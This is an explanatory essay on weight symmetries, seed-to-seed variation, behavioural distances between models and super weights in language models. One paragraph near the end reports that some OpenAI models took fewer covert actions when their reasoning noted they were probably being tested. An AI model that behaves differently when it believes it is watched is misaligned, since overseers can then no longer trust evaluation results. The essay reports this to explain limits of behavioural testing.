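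A typical unit has many incoming weights and a fitted constant, called the bias. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give the general rule that multiplying all of a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias by c, and dividing all its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Each hidden unit can have its own c. A weight can therefore be made a thousand times larger without changing any prediction, so its size is not by itself evidence of its importance. Some comparisons between weights into the same unit remain valid. If a first-layer unit multiplies a student's Portuguese grade by 2 and her absences by −1, rescaling the unit changes both numbers but not their ratio.

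A network's symmetries depend on its activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Rescaling the weights out of a tanh unit cannot compensate for rescaling the weights into it, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all these weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

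The order of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, because the next layer sums the contributions of all the units and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orderings, a number with 13,020 digits, and a network with 32 such layers has more than 10^416,000. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that neither the usual random starting weights nor training favours any ordering, so separate runs end with different ones. The weight in row 17 and column 40 of a matrix is generally unrelated to the weight in the same place after another run.

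### Queries and keys

Transformers have a larger freedom in their attention layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are copies of the attention calculation that run side by side with their own weights. If x and y are the vectors at two positions, the query is xW_Q, the key is yW_K, and the score for their match is

(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

Now take any invertible matrix A. Replace W_Q by W_Q A, and W_K by W_K A⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new score is

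x W_Q A (W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ yᵀ = x W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ yᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

which is the old one. As a small example, the query (3, 4) and the key (2, 1) have a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both through the same angle can turn them into (5, 0) and (2, −1), whose score is also 10. The query's larger component is now zero, and no output has changed.

For a head whose queries have 128 components, the matrix A has 16,384 entries to choose. The matrices that produce the head's values and output can be changed in a similar way, and the heads can be put in any order. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate an earlier theorem that these are the only symmetries of such an attention layer, except at a negligible set of weights.

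Many current language models restrict this freedom by using rotary position encoding, which encodes the distance between tokens. The model groups the components of each query into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, and does the same to the keys. The score becomes x W_Q R W_Kᵀ yᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. Because R now stands between A and A⁻¹, they cancel only if A R A⁻¹ = R at every distance. Tran and colleagues show that A must then consist of one rotation and one rescaling in each plane, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives a short derivation of the same result. With 128 components, the number of free choices falls from 16,384 to 128, which still leaves single weights undetermined. If the two components in the example belong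 to the same pair, the rotation from (3, 4) to (5, 0) is still possible. Rotary encoding does not affect the freedom in the value and output matrices.

Another symmetry involves the whole network. Transformers contain normalisation steps, which bring vectors to a standard size. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows that an analyst can merge the learned parameters of these steps into neighbouring weights. The analyst can then rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer without changing the outputs, if every matrix that reads or writes those vectors is rotated to match.

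### What happens to the standard errors

When a model has several parameters, software records the sharpness of the fit in the Fisher information matrix. It computes the standard errors by inverting this matrix and taking the square roots of the inverse's diagonal entries. A model with two parameters shows how a symmetry prevents this calculation.

Let f(x) = abx, and suppose each outcome is y = abx plus normal noise with variance σ². Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of one case is −(y − abx)²/(2σ²). Its derivatives are

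with respect to a: (y − abx)bx/σ²

with respect to b: (y − abx)ax/σ²

The Fisher information is the expected value of the products of these derivatives, added up over the cases. The expected value of (y − abx)² is σ², so if k stands for the sum of all the x² divided by σ², the entries are

I(a, a) = kb², I(a, b) = I(b, a) = kab, I(b, b) = ka²

and the determinant is

kb² · ka² − (kab)² = 0

A matrix with a determinant of zero has no inverse, so the usual formula gives no standard error for a or b. Multiplying the matrix by the vector (a, −b) gives zero, so the data contain no information about raising a and lowering b in the same proportion, which is the rescaling symmetry. The product c = ab can be estimated, because the model is then cx, the information about c is k, and the standard error is 1/√k. With 100 cases, an average x² of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is 0.1.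 An estimate of 6 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 5.8 to 6.2, while a alone could be any number except zero.

An analyst can make the calculation possible by adding a small number to the diagonal, but this number then determines the result. With a = 2 and b = 3, adding 0.01 gives a standard error of about 5.5 for a, and adding 1 gives about 0.55.

Training returns particular values for a and b, but these depend partly on the starting values. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) mention in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that when the steps are very small, the difference between the squared weights into and out of a unit stays constant. Here that difference is a² − b². If the best product is 6 and training starts at a = 3 and b =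 0.1, it ends at about a = 3.46 and b = 1.73. If it starts at a = 0.1 and b = 3, the two final values are swapped, so a researcher who interpreted a would be interpreting the starting point as well as the data.

Large networks contain many directions of this kind. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, study fully connected ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each. They prove that the greatest number of independent directions in which the weights can change the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 parameters, so at most 221 directions matter. In wide networks the lost share is far smaller. Deng and colleagues put it at roughly 1/(W + 1) for a deep network with W units in each layer, or about 0.02 per cent when W is 4,096.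 Yet every non-zero weight into or out of a hidden unit takes part in at least one of the lost directions, so the formula fails for all of them. (For singular models like these, statisticians have a replacement for the parameter count called the learning coefficient.)

### Hidden symmetries

If rescaling and reordering were the only symmetries, researchers would know exactly which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report that this is settled for tanh networks because, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ at most in the order of their units and in reversals of sign.

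ReLU networks are more complicated because a unit can be off for every input. A unit that computes max(0, ax + b) always gives zero when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1. No rescaling turns 0 into −1, so researchers call this a hidden symmetry. Duplicate units produce another, because if two units both compute max(0, x) and have output weights v₁ and v₂, the function depends on these weights only through their sum.

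*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce such redundancy. It also proves that when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a region of weight space with positive volume contains no hidden symmetries. Zhao and colleagues report that the paper's experiments found hidden symmetries less often in wider networks and more often in deeper ones. Grillo and Montúfar extend the proof to all fully connected architectures whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units. The "most" in their title refers to architectures. Their theorem guarantees that each one has some region where the function determines the weights up to scale and order, but it doesn't establish how large that region is or whether training ends inside it. They also construct a region where the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though every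 unit is needed.

Deng and colleagues study rules for changing weights that preserve the function of every network of a given design. They prove that rescaling and reordering are the only such rules that satisfy a strong smoothness condition. The examples of hidden symmetry are consistent with this result because they exist only at particular weights. For example, an analyst can freely change the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, but no smooth rule extends that change to every other network.

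When a network has no hidden symmetries, its function contains a great deal of information about its weights. Stock and Gribonval cite an algorithm by Rolnick and Kording that reconstructs a ReLU network's weights, up to scale and order, from its outputs at carefully chosen inputs. They also cite an attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovers a remote model's parameters almost as precisely as a computer stores them. These methods show that a network's function can tightly constrain its weights, but not that its training data do. Two training runs on the same data generally produce networks that compute slightly different functions.

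### Joining two trained networks by a straight line

Symmetries might nevertheless explain most of the difference between separately trained networks. Researchers test this by averaging two networks' weights in varying proportions, which traces a straight line in weight space, and measuring the loss (prediction error) at points on that line. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends.

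Averaging the weights of two networks without first aligning their units can fail even when the networks compute the same function. For example, |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). One network might compute it with input weights of 1 and −1, and another with −1 and 1, while both have output weights of 1. Their average has input weights of 0 and 0, so it always outputs zero. Reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging produces a network that still computes |x|.

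Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that reordering neurons is enough to connect networks trained from different starting weights. *BUMP* (2026) outlines the work that followed. Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture with a set of matching methods called Git Re-Basin, but only for networks that used a particular kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues extended the result to networks with other normalisation or none. In 2025, Theus and colleagues connected transformers for the first time, using a broader class of symmetries.

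Another approach is to build networks that lack the symmetries. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, fixed a few randomly chosen weights in each row of every matrix and trained only the rest. The positions of the fixed weights differed from row to row, so the units were no longer interchangeable. Every run used the same fixed values. In tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and a graph of scientific papers, they could average two separately trained networks without aligning them first. This worked better than averaging ordinary networks aligned with Git Re-Basin, and sometimes the barrier vanished.

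Lim and colleagues also tried replacing the simple function with one that mixes the units together. They proved that this removed both the reordering and the rescaling symmetries, whereas for the fixed weights they proved it only for reordering. Yet the mixing function did worse than Git Re-Basin, so provably removing a symmetry is evidently not enough. Bürgin and colleagues explain this by noting that a network receives only a small part of the inputs it could receive. A unit that cannot use one pixel of an image may be able to recover its brightness from neighbouring pixels, so it can still take over another unit's role. The important question is whether the exchange requires much larger weights, which training tends to avoid. This fits Lim and colleagues' experiments, where the fixed weights had to be much larger than typical starting weights, for example around 1 when the trained ones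 were around 0.03.

Li and Shen applied the alignment approach to publicly available transformers from different training runs. These included vision transformers, which classify images, and language models from the Pythia family. Their method tunes a separate set of rotations and other symmetries for each network to reduce the loss along the line between the two networks' weights.

| Loss barrier | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 1 billion | Large vision transformer |
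|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.28 | 4.60 | 6.47 |
| Aligning weights by similarity | 6.04 | 4.75 | 6.48 |
| Earlier method tuned on the loss | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Li and Shen's method | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

For language models, these barriers are easier to understand in terms of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a barrier of 0.18 raises it by about 20 per cent, while one of 6.28 multiplies it by more than 500. The low barriers show that separately trained transformers need not be isolated from one another in weight space.

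But these results give only limited support to the idea that such networks are the same apart from symmetries. Making the weights as similar as possible barely helped, and it slightly raised the barrier for the larger Pythia model. The successful methods searched directly for a line with low loss and had a great many numbers they could adjust to find one. A low barrier therefore doesn't mean that the aligned weights agree entry by entry, or even that the networks compute the same function, since different functions can have the same average loss. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, an open language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may explain the difference. Tran and colleagues found that whether they could connect two transformers also depended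 on the type of position encoding.

### Symmetries as a choice of units

A weight can still have meaning even if it can take any positive value without changing the function. The number we give a length can also be any positive value, depending on the unit. A table is 2 metres or 200 centimetres long, and people can compare lengths once they agree on which unit to use. Efron chose such a unit for the newborns when he measured every predictor in standard deviations.

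Analysts can adopt similar conventions for networks, such as rescaling each ReLU unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, and numbering the units by the size of their output weights. Zhao and colleagues describe researchers who study collections of plausible networks and convert each one to a standard form to avoid counting the same function many times. If there are no hidden symmetries or ties, each function then has a single set of weights.

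Fixing a convention also makes it possible to compute standard errors for single parameters. If the product ab in the model abx is estimated to be 6, with a standard error of 0.1, then setting b = 1 makes a equal to 6, with the same standard error. Requiring a and b to be equal and positive instead makes a about 2.45, with a standard error of about 0.02. Both conventions give valid intervals for a, and both intervals restate what the data show about the product.

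Training often applies part of a convention, because many developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. If ab must equal 6, then a² + b² is smallest when a and b are the same size. Deng and colleagues note that weight decay balances the weights into and out of a ReLU unit in the same way. The final scale of a trained weight is therefore less arbitrary than the symmetry alone would suggest, but weight decay does not fix the order of the units.

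Conventions about order are more fragile than conventions about scale. If units are numbered by the size of their output weights, and two units have weights of 1.00 and 1.01, training on a few new cases could reverse their ranking, and the weights labelled "unit 5" would then belong to a different unit. Setting a hidden unit's incoming weights to a standard size makes its numbers definite, but it doesn't identify anything outside the network that the unit measures, as the metre does for the length of a table or a door. Symmetries therefore show that raw weights can't be interpreted as they stand. Showing that the weights would still lack meaning after standardisation would need a separate argument about what the units respond to and whether the same units reappear when the network is trained again.

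The choice of convention also affects summaries of a network's activations, one of the proposed replacements for single weights. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often compare networks by asking which inputs produce similar patterns of activation. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained tiny ReLU networks to decide whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They then added a unit with an output weight of zero, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. These changes left the function the same but could make the pattern of similarities almost uncorrelated with the original. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function restores a unique pattern, in which each feature counts according to its contribution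 to the output. A researcher who compares activations without such a rule may be measuring redundant units.

### Quantities that do not depend on the choice

Some combinations of weights stay the same under the known symmetries. Stock and Gribonval study one of these, the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies the weight entering it by c and divides the weight leaving it by c, so c cancels in the product. Reordering the units changes the labels on the paths but not the collection of products. For a given input, some ReLU units are on and others are off. The slope of the output with respect to one input variable is the sum of the products along all the paths from that variable that pass only through units that are on. This slope is the closest thing in the network to a regression coefficient, but it can differ from one input to the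 next.

Even a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output has 4,000 complete paths, each with its own product, and every added layer multiplies that number. In attention, the corresponding combinations are W_Q W_Kᵀ and the product of the value and output matrices, which do not depend on the choice of A or its counterpart. Li and Shen compare these products to match heads in one network with heads in another. The entries of W_Q W_Kᵀ still change if an analyst rotates the vectors that pass between layers. In the first layer, multiplying W_Q W_Kᵀ on both sides by the normalised token vectors gives a matrix that does not change under this rotation, and each of its entries is a score between two specific tokens.

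A more general solution is to compute the quantity from the function alone. Any such quantity has the same value for all sets of weights that compute the same function. This is true even for hidden symmetries that nobody has found, so no list of symmetries is needed. Examples are the output for a given text, the error rate on a set of cases, and the average change in the output when one input changes. Such a quantity can have a valid standard error even when the weights have none, as the product ab did.

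These quantities cannot distinguish networks that reach the same outputs in different ways, so an engineer who wants to know which part of a network to edit needs more information. A quantity that doesn't depend on the choice of weights can also be uninformative about the world. For example, a network that has learned only the quirks of one training set still has a well-defined average effect for every input.

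## Retrained networks compared by their behaviour

Two networks with the same error rate may still make different mistakes. To find out how much they differ, researchers can train the same design many times and change only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

### One hundred versions of BERT

The classic experiment used BERT, an early Google language model that learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, which means they trained each copy further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started with the same BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small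 final layer that chooses the label.

The first test, MNLI, has 9,815 pairs of sentences of the same kind as the training data. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They all got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. Two models typically agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels and disagreed on almost 680 pairs.

The second test, HANS, measures whether a model relies on shortcuts. A model can do well on ordinary sentence pairs by assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. This rule fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", and HANS contains many such pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

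| Pairs on which the word-overlap rule fails | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Sentence with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Sentence with a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Sentence with a conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The spread is far too wide to be noise in the test. The scores on swapped subjects and objects have a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points, and random errors would produce that much variation only if the test had about five sentences. Depending on the seed, a researcher who had fine-tuned BERT once could have concluded that it understands who did what to whom, or that it ignores word order completely.

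The models that passed also differed from the others in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss joined their weights. The two resulting groups were essentially the same as those formed by scores on the word-overlap pairs. Since every run started from the same BERT, the difference is unlikely to be just a reordering of units.

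### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that predict about equally well on new cases of the same kind as the training data. The procedure does not distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one it returns.

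They distinguish underspecification, in which retraining gives networks with different faults, from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did help it predict the diagnosis, so retraining would probably give another network with the same fault. The BERT models seem to show both patterns, since every one failed on passive sentences but only some failed when subject and object changed places.

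An epidemic model with two parameters shows how this can happen even when the formula is exactly right. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early data can determine only that difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a day. If β is 0.15 and D is 20, it is 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.1. Yet the standard equations predict that about 6 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak in the first case and about 30 per cent in the second. If an analyst fits the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast will depend on the starting value of D.

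D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in networks built for practical use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was little or no guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies chose different labels for 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, and for 51 per cent of those in a collection showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

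The medical results are less dramatic. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier also varied in accuracy on different skin types, but sampling noise could account for most of that variation, so the evidence for underspecification there is only suggestive.

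Breiman's preferred remedy was to average many models. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) says he realised only after finishing the large study that Breiman had done an early version of it on a small network with 32 minima. He accepts that averaging makes predictions more stable but doubts that it solves the problem. If several causal explanations fit the data equally well, their average is rarely the correct one, and when models vary greatly on a stress test, the averaged model can do worse than the best single one. D'Amour would rather state in advance what the model must do, test for it directly and collect better data. This seems right to me, though it helps only with requirements that somebody has thought of.

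### A distance between two models

Symmetries do not affect a network's functional behaviour, meaning what it outputs, and Su's advice to study language models statistically relies largely on that behaviour. Comparing two networks requires a measure of how far apart their outputs are. The share of answers on which they agree is a crude measure because it ignores how confident each network is.

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If one model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂, … and another gives them q₁, q₂, …, then

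KL(p, q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Suppose that the first model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the second gives (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037

in units called nats, which are bits with natural logarithms in place of logarithms to base 2. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the other direction, from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.044, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense. The Bhattacharyya distance avoids this asymmetry. It is −ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …), which is about 0.010 here in either direction.

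Both models in this example answer "yes", so counting matching answers would show no difference between them. Two models with probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) give opposite answers, but their KL divergence is only 0.0008. Because agreement and divergence can rank the same pairs of models differently, both are worth knowing.

To compare two whole models, researchers average the divergence over a set of inputs. A different set could give a different average.

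### Language models trained from scratch

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's original training. D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training five BERTs from scratch and fine-tuning each one 20 times. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, the models' scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the gender the models associated with professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the original training seed and the fine-tuning seed affected this correlation.

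*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection. It adds nine training runs at each of five sizes to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, for a total of ten runs per size. The sizes range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has a different seed, which changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter models were outliers whose loss had suddenly jumped during training.

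Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If answers were spread evenly over four options, chance agreement would be 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean agreement on 62.5 per cent of questions. So two models with nearly the same score could give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

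Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models as training went on. For the first 16 steps all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. By step 256 they had grown much more alike, because each had learned how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context in different ways, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Models differed most on rare words, and more on nouns and verbs than on words like "the". (One of the five seeds was an outlier at the largest size, which probably made those models look less alike than they usually are.)

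In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) left out both outliers. They estimated that the remaining models with 410 million parameters were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, while Pythia models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte apart. Over a text of average length in their collection, 972 bytes, a difference of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 97 bits. With that difference, anyone who had both models' probabilities for the text could easily tell which one wrote it.

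They also compared changes in behaviour with changes in weights near the end of training. The squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the KL divergence grew as about the fifth root of that number. Ten times as many steps would make the squared distance about ten times as large, but the divergence only about 1.6 times as large. The weights kept drifting after the model's behaviour had nearly settled, which is a practical reason to prefer behaviour as the target.

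The results of several studies from 2026 don't all agree. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested models from three seeds on grammar under 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. It converts accuracy to a score between 0 and 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, or about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of the cases the gap was at least 0.160, or about eight points. The scale compresses differences below chance, where many of the BERT models scored on HANS.

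*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely depending on the seed, and that larger models succeed more often. An average over seeds would then be misleading. For example, if half the models scored 30 per cent and half scored 90, the average would be 60, but no model would score close to that.

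The effect of a change in training can also depend on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with three billion parameters on an artificial language of brackets before training them on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the bracket training raised the average score on a group of tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) used a similar method on much smaller models and found set-ups in which some runs learned faster than ordinary training and others more slowly. These models are all small by current standards, and few groups can afford to train a leading model ten times, so it is unclear whether the largest models are equally sensitive to the seed.

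### Many networks on a similar path

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) found a surprising amount of common structure in how different networks behave. This matters because behaviour would be a poor target for interpretation if every network behaved in its own way. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 2,296 configurations that covered six network designs, three optimisation methods, ten random starts and various other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

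They represented each model by its probabilities for all 50,000 training images. With ten classes, nine probabilities per image are free to vary, so each model is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. They computed the Bhattacharyya distance between every pair of models and looked for a few dimensions that would reproduce those distances. The method resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

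Three dimensions accounted for 76 per cent of explained stress, a measure similar to explained variance, and 50 dimensions accounted for 98 per cent. On 10,000 test images the figures were 63 and 95 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, three dimensions accounted for 84 per cent. A network's design affected its path most, while different starting weights led to very similar paths. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

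Nearly all the networks start by giving every class about the same probability and finish by giving the correct class a probability near 1, so it is unsurprising that their paths share both ends. The first dimension mostly measures how far along the path a network is. But the networks could have taken many different routes between those ends, and they took similar ones that weren't the shortest. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses simpler linear networks to argue that the number of dimensions is small because of the task, not because the networks are inflexible. If so, researchers can learn something about the photographs as well as the networks from the common path, and they have learned nothing comparable from single weights.

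The result is also compatible with the BERT experiment. The distances are averages over photographs of one kind, so two networks could be close together in this space and still differ greatly on pixelated images. Small differences can also matter to people affected by the decisions on which two networks disagree.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

The main weakness of behaviour as a target for interpretation is that researchers observe it only on the inputs they try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so they can try almost none of them. The 100 BERT models would have looked interchangeable to anyone who had tested them only on MNLI.

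Models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that make different predictions from models that make the same prediction based on different features of the input. Similarly, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that during training, the smallest Pythia models learned to interpret ambiguous words in much the same way across seeds, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers.

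Behavioural tests are also harder to interpret when a model can tell a test from ordinary use. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported in 2025 that some of OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when they wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A low rate of bad behaviour in such a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. More test questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

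Researchers can reduce these problems. They can draw inputs at random from real use, which makes the test harder to recognise and its results more relevant. They can also change one detail at a time, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they replaced "a doctor" with "a man" or "a woman" in otherwise identical sentences. And they can give the result a margin of error. If a model makes no serious mistake on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that future inputs come from the same population. That could still mean up to 3,000 serious mistakes in a million uses, but it is a definite claim that further testing could refute. Researchers can't make a similar claim about what a raw weight stands for, because sampling more inputs doesn't reveal its meaning.

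The right margin of error depends on what the result is used for. For someone deciding whether to use a particular model, the main uncertainty is usually which questions happened to be in the test. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran the same vision-language model three times and its scores barely changed, but repeating the same questions cannot show how the model would do on others. Claims about a training method must also allow for differences between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

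With enough runs, researchers can separate the two sources of error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test questions. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained networks.

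## Single weights that do matter

Most single weights in a language model barely affect its behaviour, which is one reason researchers study the behaviour rather than individual weights. There are a few extreme exceptions. In some models with billions of weights, setting one particular weight to zero leaves the model unable to write a sentence.

### How many weights a model can lose

Engineers often prune a language model, which means setting some of its weights to zero, to make it smaller and cheaper to run. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that engineers can remove the smallest 30 to 50 per cent of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining it. If they remove more than a certain share, performance collapses quickly.

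Deleting the smallest weights is the crudest pruning method. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that it gave the highest perplexity of the methods compared. Two others, SparseGPT and Wanda, kept perplexity close to the original in most models. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. But it raised Falcon-7B's perplexity from 19.9 to 85.7.

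Models tolerate the loss of whole layers less well. Removing 12.5 per cent of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, with the method in *PIP* (2025) raised its perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6, and removing 31.2 per cent raised it to 35.3. Removing 29.2 per cent of the smaller OPT-1.3B raised its perplexity from 16.9 to 98.9.

Despite these results, the deleted weights may have been contributing to the model's output. Two weights may do the same job, in which case the model can lose either one but not both. Similarly, the random forest in the cancer study still worked without the 348 genes it had first used.

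The effect of damage also depends greatly on which weights are damaged. For *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on six languages and noted which weights changed least. Disturbing a random 1 per cent of the model's weights gave a perplexity of 6.8 on Chinese text, while disturbing the 1 per cent that had changed least gave a perplexity of over 71,000. They also reported that changing a single parameter in certain places destroyed the model's command of language.

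### One number in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a simple way to locate such parameters, which they named super weights. The method starts from a few activations that, in many language models, are far larger than the rest and appear in the same place whatever the text.

The spikes begin in the feed-forward part of an early layer. This part computes a long list of hidden activations h₁, h₂, … and multiplies them by a matrix W called the down projection. Entry j of the output is

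yⱼ = Wⱼ₁h₁ + Wⱼ₂h₂ + Wⱼ₃h₃ + …

Each output yⱼ is usually a sum of thousands of small terms Wⱼₖhₖ that partly cancel. But if one hidden activation hₖ and the weight Wⱼₖ that multiplies it are both very large, their product is much larger than the sum of the other terms, and yⱼ ≈ Wⱼₖhₖ. In an invented example, an activation of 400 and a weight of 2 contribute 800, while 11,000 other terms of size 0.01 with random signs add up to about 1.

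To find the weight, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection spike. In Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, this happens in layer 2. The output spikes at entry 3968 and the input at entry 7003, so the super weight is in row 3968 and column 7003. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest spikes have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the highest number, with six.

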